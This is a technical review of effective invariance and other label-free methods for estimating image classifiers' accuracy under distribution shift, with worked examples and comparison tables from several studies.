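Grayscale's correlation is further below rotation's on CINIC-10 than on the other two sets, with an r of 0.835 compared with 0.917. Grayscale's rho, 0.860, is higher than its r, so some of the gap probably comes from a curved relationship or a few outlying models rather than from a worse ranking.

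### Augmentation compared with more training data

In the ImageNet pool, models trained on more data tend to have higher EI as well as higher accuracy. But many of them are also very large, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the data. Comparing only ResNet-50 networks removes most of the difference in size. Deng and colleagues compared 14 trained on altered copies of the ImageNet images (data augmentation) with three trained on additional real images.

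The 14 augmented networks are a mixed group:

- Three used automatically chosen or random combinations of standard alterations: AutoAugment, Fast AutoAugment and RandAugment.
- Six used stronger methods, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, and AugMix, which blends several altered versions of the same picture.
- Five used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes calculated to fool it.

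The three networks trained on more data are SSL-ResNet-50, SWSL-ResNet-50 and ResNet-50-BiTM. The first two learned from a teacher network's predictions on large collections of web images, and ResNet-50-BiTM was pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21K.

The augmented networks follow the same line as the main pool on the validation images and ImageNet-R, but deviate from it on ImageNet-A. The three networks trained on more data stay near the line on all three sets and have fairly high accuracy and EI. Deng and colleagues conclude that more data seems to improve invariance and accuracy more effectively than augmentation, especially on ImageNet-A, but they call this an initial observation that needs more experiments.

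Other researchers' accuracy measurements partly support them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation added at most a few percentage points on ImageNet-A, and that adversarial training lowered accuracy. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports ImageNet-A accuracy of 2.17% for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 11.41% for one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images. The figures from Gavrikov and Keuper below are for ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet.

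| Training method | ImageNet validation (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, second network | 75.8 | 1.85 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 3.65 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 3.85 |
| PixMix, longer version | 78.1 | 6.25 |
| TIMM recipe A1 | 80.1 | 11.03 |
| TorchVision recipe, version 2 | 80.3 | 16.73 |

The last two rows are evidence that data does not always matter more than training method. Both recipes change several parts of training at once, and the TorchVision network scores above the 11.41% of the network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The two studies may have prepared their images differently, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a better recipe can clearly improve accuracy on ImageNet-A about as much as ten times more data does. None of the 14 networks in the comparison used either recipe, and nobody has reported EI for the two networks that did, so it is unknown whether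 they lie on the line.

ImageNet-A is also poorly suited to this comparison because all 14 augmented networks share their architecture and training images with the networks used to filter it. The three others were trained on different images and so probably make different mistakes, which gives them an advantage on a set made of the filter networks' mistakes. A DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet also got only about 2% right, so shared architecture isn't the only cause. ImageNet-A may be unusually hard for any network trained on ImageNet alone, however good its invariance.

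If all three networks had scored above the other 14, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 680 ways to choose three networks from 17 picks the top three. But the three differ from the others in more than the amount of data. Two of them learned from a teacher, and the third is a ResNetV2, which has a slightly different design. The augmented group also includes five adversarially trained networks, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that none of the adversarially trained networks they tested reached 2.5% on ImageNet-A. A fair test would train one ResNet-50 design on increasing amounts of data, with and without augmentation, and repeat each run several times.

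Deng and colleagues suggest that large collections help because they contain more geometric variation. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) supports this, concluding that invariance generally comes from the training data. Training made networks more invariant to the kinds of variation found among ImageNet pictures and less invariant to other kinds. But most photographs on the web are upright, so a bigger collection doesn't necessarily contain a larger share of rotated objects. The extra data could also have raised EI by making the networks more confident, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

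### Related models and narrower pools

A pool of 150 models provides less evidence than 150 independent experiments would, because many of the models are closely related. The six ConvNeXt networks with extra data are three sizes of one design, each at two image resolutions. The ten SSL and SWSL networks are five designs, each trained in two ways. Seven others are VGG networks, and all 150 models were trained on ImageNet.

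The close relationships among the models make the correlation less certain but don't account for it. For 150 independent models, an r of 0.929 has a 95% interval of about 0.90 to 0.95. If the pool is equivalent to only 40 independent models, a number chosen for illustration, the interval widens to 0.87 to 0.96. The 95% bands in the plots treat each model as a separate draw, so they are probably too narrow as well.

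A user who has to choose between a few good models faces a bigger problem, because r shrinks when the models are more alike. If the scatter around the line stays the same and k is the spread of EI scores in the smaller pool divided by their spread in the full one, the new correlation is

r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

If the scatter around the trend line stays the same, halving the spread of EI scores lowers the correlation from 0.929 to 0.78, and reducing the spread to a fifth lowers it to 0.45. The strong correlation across 150 models is therefore compatible with a weak one across a shortlist of ten similar transformers. Deng and colleagues do not report correlations within a single model family or a narrow range of EI scores, which would show whether the scatter does stay the same.

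Differences among the models in a pool can also create correlations that disappear in a more uniform pool. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, to check earlier claims linking robustness to properties such as a model's reliance on shape rather than texture. With the architecture fixed, many of the earlier correlations no longer held. Some relationships also differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest, so a single coefficient for the whole pool was misleading. Gavrikov and Keuper didn't measure EI. Deng and colleagues' 14 augmented ResNet-50s provide a smaller test with the architecture fixed, and they follow the line on the validation images and ImageNet-R.

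Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, combined 173 ImageNet models with 89 vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images and captions. They checked how well accuracy on the ordinary validation images predicts accuracy elsewhere. Rho was 0.954 on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.452 on ImageNet-R. The vision-language models followed different lines from the ImageNet models, and sometimes from each other. The 150-model study includes no vision-language models, so its fitted lines may not hold for them. Anyone adding them to a pool should first check the relationship on some labelled images.

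## Correlation across many test sets for one model

A dataset-centric comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the test set. Comparing many models on one test set helps with choosing a model, but an operator who already has one usually wants to know how accurate it is on incoming pictures. If effective invariance (EI) and accuracy rise and fall together across many labelled test sets, the operator can measure EI on a new, unlabelled set and estimate the accuracy from it.

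### Estimating accuracy from a fitted line

The tester first needs labelled test sets on which the model's accuracy varies widely. ImageNet-C provides them without new labelling, because a blurred or noisy copy of a labelled photograph keeps its label. The tester computes the model's accuracy and average EI on each corrupted set and fits a straight line to the points. For a new set, the tester computes only the EI and uses the line to estimate the accuracy.

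Here is a made-up example with five corrupted sets:

| Set | EI | Accuracy | Logit-scaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 30% | −0.85 |
| B | 0.30 | 42% | −0.32 |
| C | 0.40 | 50% | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 64% | 0.58 |
| E | 0.60 | 72% | 0.94 |

The least-squares slope is the sum of (EI − 0.40) × (scaled accuracy), which is 0.448, divided by the sum of (EI − 0.40)², which is 0.10. The line also passes through the two averages, 0.40 and 0.07, so

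scaled accuracy = 4.48 × EI − 1.72

Suppose the model has an EI of 0.45 on a new unlabelled test set. The line gives 4.48 × 0.45 − 1.72 = 0.30, and undoing the logit scaling gives an estimated accuracy of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.30)), or about 57%.

Each model needs its own line. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in confidence, and therefore in EI.

### Results on ImageNet-C

For each network, Deng and colleagues correlated EI with accuracy across the ImageNet-C sets. Their main paper covers three networks, and the *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance* adds three more. ViT-Base is a vision transformer, and the other five are convolutional.

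| Network | Rotation r | Rotation rho | Grayscale r | Grayscale rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.954 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.937 | 0.963 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.938 | 0.958 | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| RepVGG-B2 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.936 | 0.968 |
| Inception-V4 | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.963 |

Both figure captions call these correlations negative. That must be a mistake, because the values are positive and the text describes higher accuracy on sets with higher EI.

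Some of the grayscale values also look like copying errors. ViT-Base and EfficientNet-B2 have identical pairs of coefficients, and so do ResNet-152 and Inception-V4. DenseNet-121's grayscale pair is the same as ViT-Base's rotation pair. Three matches to the third decimal place are unlikely to be coincidence. The overall finding probably holds, since every value is above 0.9, but the table is poor evidence about which transformation works better.

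Rho is higher than r in every row, so EI ranks the corrupted sets in nearly the right order, but a straight line fits them somewhat less well. A curve might give better estimates.

Even with a correlation of 0.938, accuracy estimates can have sizeable errors. If a network's accuracies on the corrupted sets centre on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, then when the estimate is 50%, the true accuracy is between 41% and 59% about two thirds of the time. Labelling 35 randomly chosen images would give a similarly precise estimate. Deng and colleagues report only correlations for EI, so the actual errors are unknown.

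### Why corruptions make this an easy case

Adding noise to a photograph makes a classifier less accurate. It also tends to lower the classifier's confidence and make its predictions less stable, so EI falls too. Any other measure that worsens as image quality drops will also correlate with accuracy across ImageNet-C, even if it has nothing to do with rotation or colour.

A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Let r₁ be the correlation between accuracy and the amount of damage to the images, and r₂ the correlation between EI and the same damage. If nothing else connects accuracy with EI, the correlation between them is

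r = r₁ × r₂

If r₁ and r₂ are both −0.97, r is 0.94, which is about the value Deng and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that damage is the only link, but no other link is needed to explain the published correlations.

Simpler measures do just as well on these sets. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) ranked corrupted sets by a network's average confidence, without using transformed copies. Rho was 0.990 for ViT-Base and 0.984 for DenseNet-121, compared with 0.980 and 0.958 for rotation EI. The two studies may have used different pretrained versions of these networks, so the small differences mean little, but rotating the images brought no visible benefit. For four networks, rho was above 0.95 even with a score that does not use confidence and measures only how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

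Accuracy is harder to predict for some networks. In a 2025 benchmark, Deng and colleagues found that average confidence accounted for 96% of the variance in DenseNet-121's accuracy on ImageNet-C but only 54% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. None of the six networks in the EI table is a ConvNeXt.

The corrupted sets in ImageNet-C also all contain the same 50,000 photographs, so they have the same mix of objects. In a real deployment, that mix can change. Removing colour changes GoogLeNet's predictions for food far more often than for vehicles, so a test set with more food could have a lower grayscale EI even if the network classified its colour pictures just as accurately.

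### Training a network to identify the rotation

A year before they introduced EI, Deng, Gould and Zheng used rotation differently. In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021), they trained networks both to classify a picture and to identify whether it was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

The classification and rotation tasks use the same features. One final layer turns them into class probabilities and another into probabilities for the four angles. Training minimises the sum of the loss for classifying the upright picture and the loss for identifying the angle, the latter averaged over all four orientations. The tester makes the rotated copies and so knows the correct angle for each, which means rotation accuracy can be measured on any test set, even one without class labels.

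Adding rotation training as a second task did not noticeably reduce classification accuracy. A ResNet-26 classified 92.84% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with rotation training and 92.86% without it. Deng and colleagues also tried jigsaw puzzles as the second task. Jigsaw accuracy correlated with classification accuracy almost as strongly, but classification accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

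The correlation study used 500 labelled test sets, all altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Of these, 75 were the CIFAR-10-C sets, and the other 425 each combined three random alterations, such as changes to brightness and sharpness. Across the 500 sets, the correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy was 0.977 for a 40-layer DenseNet. It was 0.883 for a ResNet-50 on altered COCO photographs of everyday scenes, sorted into 12 classes. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, three networks had correlations between 0.910 and 0.950.

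Deng and colleagues then fitted a line to the altered CIFAR-10 sets and used it to estimate the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, which was actually 88.15%. They compared the line with simple rules that count an image as correctly classified if the model's confidence is above a threshold, or if the entropy is below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the classes, scaled here from 0 to 1.

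| Method | Estimated accuracy (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to rotation accuracy | 91.89 | 3.74 |
| Confidence above 0.8 | 91.15 | 3.00 |
| Confidence above 0.9 | 86.85 | 1.30 |
| Entropy below 0.2 | 89.20 | 1.05 |
| Entropy below 0.3 | 93.80 | 5.65 |

Three of the four thresholds had smaller errors than the line. The network's accuracy fell by 6.6 points from about 94.75% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, while the line predicted a fall of only 2.9 points. With about 2,000 test images, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points. That is too small to explain the line's error, but it means the two best thresholds can't be ranked. For comparison, *ALSA* (2025) reports average errors of 1.2 to 5.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 for seven label-free estimators, using other networks.

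However, a serious weakness of the thresholds is that nobody knows which one to use without labels. The entropy threshold of 0.3 was the worst choice on CIFAR-10.1 but the best on three sets of natural photographs in the COCO experiment, with a typical error of 0.41 points. The confidence threshold of 0.9 did well on CIFAR-10.1 but was off by 8.25 points on those photographs, where the line was off by 2.68 points. In a third experiment, with a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers and postal digits, the line's typical error was 8.87 points and no threshold did better than 16.74.

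Rotation accuracy is of little use for comparing models, at least on the evidence of the five networks whose results Deng and colleagues list for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

| Network | Classification accuracy (%) | Rotation accuracy (%) | r across altered sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 92.53 | 91.32 | 0.990 |
| VGG-19 | 92.51 | 92.07 | 0.987 |
| ResNet-26 | 92.84 | 87.84 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.73 | 88.81 | 0.981 |
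| DenseNet-40 | 94.75 | 91.28 | 0.981 |

Within each network, the two accuracies are almost perfectly correlated across test sets. Across the five networks, the correlation between the first two columns is −0.04. Five networks are too few to estimate this correlation precisely, but they show that a strong dataset-centric correlation doesn't imply a model-centric one. EI has both kinds of correlation in the data published so far.

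### Why detecting rotation and ignoring it can both go with accuracy

One network can do well on both rotation tests, even though they seem to conflict, because the tests use different outputs. A network does well at rotation prediction if it can detect the angle, while its EI is highest if the angle changes neither the predicted class nor the confidence.

Consider an idealised network that has three features for a picture of a truck turned by an angle θ. The first, c, measures how much the object looks like a truck and doesn't depend on the angle. The other two are cos θ and sin θ. The layer that predicts the class uses only c, so its output is the same for every orientation. The layer that predicts the rotation gives each possible angle φ the score

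cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ)

This value is highest when φ equals θ, so the network identifies every rotation correctly. It still predicts "truck" each time, so its class predictions are invariant to rotation even though its features are equivariant.

Now suppose heavy noise in the image shrinks all three features to a fifth of their normal size and adds random errors of about 0.3 to each. The correct angle's lead over its nearest rivals falls from 1 to 0.2, so the random errors often put a wrong angle first and rotation accuracy drops. Classification accuracy drops too, because the class layer has the same problem with c. EI also falls, because the random errors differ between the upright and the rotated copy and a weaker signal usually means lower confidence.

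Deng and colleagues explain their 2021 result in a similar way. They suggest that because the two tasks share features, a shift that makes those features unsuitable harms both, but they did not test this separately. Real networks also match the example less neatly, because their class layer was trained only on upright pictures and nothing forced it to ignore the angle.

The two tests should give different results for objects with no visible way up, such as balls. Deng and colleagues name these objects as a limitation of rotation prediction. Suppose a network identifies 91% of rotations correctly on ordinary pictures, and a fifth of the pictures in a new set look the same at all four angles. The network can only guess the rotation of those pictures, so its rotation accuracy falls to 0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × 25 = 78%, and the line will predict a drop in classification accuracy that may not exist. EI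 may instead be too high, because a picture that looks the same after a quarter turn gets the same prediction whether or not that prediction is right. An operator with a two-task network could compute both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

### From corruptions to natural shifts

An operator's new pictures will often differ from the training data in content or style as well as quality, which may change the relationship between EI and accuracy. For example, converting black-and-white sketches to grayscale removes no colour, so it doesn't lower EI as it can for colour photographs. Grayscale EI on the sketches is then the model's average confidence, and a line fitted on colour photographs would probably overestimate accuracy.

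The EI plots contain only ImageNet-C sets, so they don't show how large such errors are. Better evidence exists for other measures. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) fitted lines for twelve ImageNet networks on noise, weather and digital corruptions. They then estimated accuracy on other corruptions, mainly blur, and on six natural test sets: the three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of video frames. They treated ImageNet-A separately.

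The rotation predictor is a new final layer trained to identify the rotation angle from the features of each otherwise unchanged network. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and covariances of the features on two sets of images. The last measure in the table is how well a linear classifier can distinguish new images from the original ones. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

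| Basis of the estimate | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no drop in accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Rotation accuracy | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Distinguishing new from original | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |

The Fréchet distance looks excellent on corruptions, but its error triples on natural shifts. The error of the last measure grows fivefold, and is then almost as large as the error from assuming that accuracy doesn't drop. The error of rotation accuracy grows only slightly, but it was already the largest of the three on corruptions. Using the network's average confidence as the estimate, without fitting a line, gives an error of about 9 points on the natural sets, lower than all three.

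The choice of corruptions also matters. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on the blur group instead, rotation's error on natural shifts rose from 11.5 to 18.9 points. Predictions for ImageNet-A were poor whichever sets they used for fitting. Even with lines fitted on the natural sets, rotation's error there was 65.4 points.

A strong correlation on natural sets would not be enough to make the estimates reliable. The measure based on distinguishing new images from original ones correlated fairly well with the loss of accuracy across the natural sets, yet gave the worst estimates. Guillory and colleagues attribute this to the lines being overfitted to the corrupted sets, while the natural sets followed a different line. To trust an estimate from EI, we would need to know that natural sets lie on the same line as the corrupted ones.

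Later results are mixed. In a 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues, two confidence-based estimates fitted DenseNet-121's accuracy very closely on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet. In *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) tested a rule that estimates accuracy by counting the images classified with confidence above 0.8. Its error was 1.8 points on 30 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.1 and 8.2 points on 20 sets of Flickr photographs, one for each year from 2001 to 2020. This rule uses no fitted line, so accuracy on natural images can be harder to estimate for reasons other than a poor line fit.

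*K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023) fitted estimators on 1,000 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set and did not find the same contrast for rotation prediction. The rotation-based estimates had a typical error of 7.3 points on CIFAR-10.1, 6.4 on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.1 and 7.8 on Flickr photographs. Deng and colleagues reported an error of 3.74 points on CIFAR-10.1, just over half as large, so the error evidently depends a lot on the network and on the altered sets used to fit the line.

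An operator can check a line by labelling a small random sample of the new pictures. With 100 labels, the model's measured accuracy has a margin of error of at most about 10 points, which is small enough to reveal the worst failures in the table above.

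## Comparison with other ways to estimate accuracy without labels

Several other methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images, or at least rank models by it. Most use only the predictions on the original images. Effective invariance (EI) also needs predictions on rotated or grayscale copies, so the extra computation is worthwhile only if those copies provide information that the simpler methods miss.

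### The main rivals

**Average confidence** is the mean of a model's confidences over the new pictures. For a well-calibrated model, it equals the accuracy. Models are often overconfident on shifted data, which makes the estimate too high.

**Difference of confidences (DoC)** uses labelled in-distribution (ID) images to correct for this:

estimated accuracy = ID accuracy − (average confidence on ID images − average confidence on new images)

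Suppose a model has an ID accuracy of 80%, and its average confidence is 0.85 on the ID images and 0.70 on the new images. DoC gives 80 − 15 = 65%, while average confidence alone gives 70%. For a single model, the two estimates differ by the same amount on every test set, here five points, so they rank test sets identically. They can rank models differently because that amount varies between models.

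**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** estimates accuracy as the share of new images whose confidence exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold separately for each model using labelled in-distribution images, rather than using a fixed value such as 0.8 or 0.9, which works on some test sets and fails on others. If the model classifies 80% of the labelled images correctly, the threshold is set so that 80% of those images have confidence above it. If 62% of the new images then exceed the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 62%.

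**Agreement between models** is the share of images to which two models assign the same class. When the models disagree on an image, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of the images, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It can be much higher, because models also make some of the same mistakes.

A method called agreement-on-the-line avoids this by using many models. For each pair of models, the tester plots agreement on the new images against agreement on ID images, using probit scaling. The points often lie close to a straight line, and the models' accuracies often follow nearly the same line. The tester can fit the line to the agreements without labels, then use it to convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimate for the new images.

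**The nuclear norm** summarises a table of probabilities with one row for each of n images and one column for each of K classes. The singular values of this table measure how strongly its rows extend in each of several independent directions. The score is

(sum of the singular values) / √(min(n, K) × n)

When there are at least as many images as classes, a model that is certain of every prediction and predicts all K classes equally often has a nuclear norm score of 1. The score is 1/√K for a model that is certain but always predicts the same class, and 1/K for a model that gives every class the same probability. For ten classes, these values are 1, 0.32 and 0.10. The nuclear norm can therefore detect when a model confidently assigns every image to a few classes, a failure that average confidence and EI can miss.

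It works less well when the test set itself is unbalanced. If 91% of the images belong to one of ten classes and 1% to each of the others, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores only (√0.91 + 9 × √0.01) / √10 = 0.59.

### Labels, models and computing cost

| Method | Needs labelled ID images | Needs several models | Predictions per new image and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | No | No | 1 |
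| DoC | Yes | No | 1 |
| ATC | Yes | No | 1 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Nuclear norm | No | No | 1 |
| EI with grayscale | No | No | 2 |
| EI with rotation | No | No | 4 |
| Neighbourhood invariance (NI), ten altered copies | No | No | 10 |

The three methods that need labelled ID images also require a prediction for each of those images, but only once per model. Ranking 150 models on 50,000 new images takes 7.5 million predictions with average confidence and 30 million with rotation EI. ATC takes 15 million the first time if there are also 50,000 ID images.

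The need for labels will often matter more than this difference in work. Developers normally have labelled ID images left over from testing, but someone who downloads a finished model may not. Agreement takes little extra work for a tester who is already comparing many models, but a tester with only one would have to find or train others.

### A second test of effective invariance

*Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared EI with average confidence, DoC and ATC on 140 ImageNet models and 101 CIFAR-10 models. The ImageNet models come from the same library as the 150 in the original EI study, and most were in that study too. The results are therefore useful for comparing the methods, but they don't test EI on a fresh set of models.

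The table gives Pearson's r followed by Spearman's rho.

| Test set | EI | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.889 / 0.884 | 0.609 / 0.501 | 0.982 / 0.979 | 0.993 / 0.990 |
| ObjectNet | 0.961 / 0.949 | 0.788 / 0.777 | 0.819 / 0.834 | 0.841 / 0.860 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.914 / 0.814 | 0.736 / 0.625 | 0.898 / 0.862 | 0.937 / 0.887 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.893 / 0.853 | 0.742 / 0.711 | 0.911 / 0.919 | 0.948 / 0.915 |
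| ImageNet-Blur | 0.870 / 0.831 | 0.711 / 0.730 | 0.781 / 0.776 | 0.882 / 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.882 / 0.645 | 0.581 / 0.464 | 0.877 / 0.761 | 0.851 / 0.436 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.886 / 0.905 | 0.982 / 0.972 | 0.992 / 0.985 | 0.991 / 0.982 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.913 / 0.936 | 0.978 / 0.887 | 0.985 / 0.953 | 0.983 / 0.937 |

EI is clearly the best of the four methods on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely resemble the training data, its r is about 0.1 lower than ATC's.

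ATC has a built-in advantage on such sets. Its thresholds are set so that it reproduces each model's accuracy on labelled ID images exactly, which makes its correlation on those images 1 by construction. ImageNet-V2 differs only slightly from those images, and models keep nearly the same order on it. A tester who has the labels for ATC could therefore rank models for ImageNet-V2 about as well by their ID accuracy alone. EI does not use these labels, and Liu and colleagues did not try correcting it with labelled images in the same way.

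Average confidence is a fairer comparison for EI because it also works without labels. EI correlates more strongly with accuracy on all six ImageNet sets, so the rotated copies add useful information there. The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable to EI. On CIFAR-10.1, average confidence has an r of 0.982, compared with 0.886 for EI, and needs a quarter as many predictions. On CINIC-10, EI has the lower r but the higher rho.

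EI's correlations are mostly a little lower than in the original study. On ImageNet-A, for example, rho is 0.645 instead of 0.778. The formula may be part of the reason, because Liu and colleagues describe EI as the product of the two confidences, without the square root. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.40 then give 0.36 instead of 0.60. Omitting the square root doesn't change which of two images scores higher, but it can change which of two models has the higher average.

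They also ran a dataset-centric comparison, with two networks on 95 ImageNet-C sets. Average confidence did better than EI for both, with an r of 0.987 against 0.932 for EfficientNet-B2 and 0.960 against 0.938 for Inception-V4. On corrupted images, rotating the pictures brought no benefit over average confidence, even when both methods used the same networks and test sets.

### Weighting in similar test images

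Liu and colleagues point out that EI and average confidence score each image separately, so a misleading confidence on one image directly affects the average. In one of their examples, a model misclassified an ImageNet-R image with a confidence of 0.991, while another classified it correctly with a confidence of only 0.245.

Their remedy replaces each image's score with a weighted average over similar test images. For image i, the method uses every image j whose rotated copy gets the same predicted class as the rotated copy of i. The weight w_ij is the dot product of the two lists of probabilities for the rotated copies, and

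new score of i = Σ w_ij × (score of j) / Σ w_ij

For the wrong but confident model, four such images had weights of 0.653, 0.766, 0.815 and 0.785 and confidences of 0.207, 0.217, 0.721 and 0.525. The weighted average of these confidences was 0.431, far below the original 0.991. The other model's score rose from 0.245 to 0.839.

Across the whole ImageNet-R test set, the weighting raised EI's rho from 0.814 to 0.931. The gain was smaller on ObjectNet (0.949 to 0.972) and ImageNet-A (0.645 to 0.692). The weighting did not help on sets close to the training data, where rho stayed about the same on ImageNet-V2 and fell from 0.905 to 0.886 on CIFAR-10.1. It also helped ATC, so ATC remained slightly ahead of EI on ImageNet-R, with a rho of 0.946. The weighting made little difference in the dataset-centric comparison.

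Giving all images in a group the same weight had almost no effect, with a rho of 0.816 on ImageNet-R. This is expected because replacing every score in a group with the group's average leaves the overall average unchanged, so any gain must come from unequal weights.

A rough calculation suggests what the unequal weights do. Let b_i be the model's confidence on the rotated copy of image i. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many classes, w_ij is close to b_i × b_j. The factor b_i then cancels, and every image in the group gets the same new score:

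Σ b_j × (score of j) / Σ b_j

The method gives the most weight to images that the model classifies confidently after rotation. It may therefore work more by giving less weight to images on which the model is unsure after rotation than by finding images that look alike.

The rotated copies seem to matter. When Liu and colleagues formed the groups from the original pictures instead, EI's rho on ImageNet-R was 0.743, lower than with no weighting. Grayscale copies worked nearly as well as rotated ones, with a rho of 0.922. But on ImageNet-A, the choice of pictures hardly mattered.

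The weighting adds little computing time to EI, which already needs the rotated copies. The weighting itself took about three seconds per model on 30,000 images.

### Conflicting results on wildlife photographs

In the first version of their study, Deng and colleagues noted that their ImageNet test sets did not cover geographic shift, in which the new pictures come from different places. iWildCam tests this by having classifiers identify 182 classes of animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at locations that were not in the training data.

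EI did poorly when Liu and colleagues tried it there. Its r was 0.337, or 0.402 with the weighting, compared with 0.635 for average confidence. These figures are uncertain because the pool was small (35 models in the main text, 34 in the appendix list). Treating 35 models as independent gives a 95% interval for r of 0.00 to 0.60 for unweighted EI and 0.38 to 0.80 for average confidence.

Other studies report different results for label-free methods on iWildCam. Liu and colleagues found a rho of 0.445 for average confidence, while Deng and colleagues found 0.912 in their 2025 study of confidence and dispersity. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, the best of ten methods was ATC, at 0.669.

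The pools of models differ, which could explain some of this. Liu and colleagues used only ResNet-50 networks, trained with different methods and settings. Some of these methods may change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy much. The 2025 study used 66 models with various architectures and learning rates. A more varied pool usually gives a higher correlation.

The measures of success also differ. Liu and colleagues used ordinary accuracy, while the 2025 study used macro-F1. The F1 score of a class is

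F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is its average over all classes, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Suppose 910 of 1,000 photographs show deer and the rest show nine rarer animals, ten photographs each. A model that always answers "deer" has an accuracy of 91.0% and a macro-F1 of 0.10. A second model recognises every rare animal but mistakes 108 deer for rare animals, 12 for each kind. Its accuracy is slightly lower, at 89.2%, but its macro-F1 is 0.66.

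A label-free score can match one of these rankings and contradict the other. The first model would also be perfectly invariant to rotation. Computing EI and average confidence on the same pool of models, then comparing each with both accuracy and macro-F1, would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the measure.

### Neighbourhood invariance on 27 image test sets

The benchmark by Yu and colleagues covers 1,444 models, 29 test sets and ten methods. It includes NI, the share of altered copies that receive the most common predicted class, but not EI. NI uses general image alterations and ignores confidence, so its results are only indirect evidence about the rotation and grayscale probes. The benchmark applies NI to the 27 image sets but not the two text sets.

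The table gives Spearman's rho for NI and four other methods. COTT compares a model's predicted probabilities on the new images with the mix of classes in labelled validation data.

| Test set | NI | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.596 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.845 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.846 | 0.961 | 0.838 | 0.987 | 0.500 |
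| ImageNet-R | 0.859 | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.325 |
| ObjectNet | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.973 | 0.845 | 0.674 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.818 | 0.503 | 0.197 | 0.530 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.766 | 0.717 | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.526 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.867 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.728 | 0.318 |
| iWildCam | 0.540 | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.103 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.513 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 0.632 |
| CheXpert | −0.786 | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 0.327 |

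Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a test set if its rho is above 0.7. By this standard, NI is effective on 15 of the 27 image sets, ATC on 17, agreement and COTT on 18 each, and the nuclear norm on only 7.

NI has the highest rho of all ten methods on ImageNet-A and CINIC-10. Its lead on ImageNet-A is large, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that EI had a higher rho than ATC on that test set. Both invariance scores also have a higher rho than ATC on ObjectNet, but a lower one on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

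Yu and colleagues tested NI at all five severities of ImageNet-C and of a smaller version with 200 classes, and on both its correlation with accuracy declined as severity increased. The 0.790 in the table comes from the highest severity alone. But NI does well on ObjectNet, where accuracy also falls sharply, so a large shift doesn't always weaken it.

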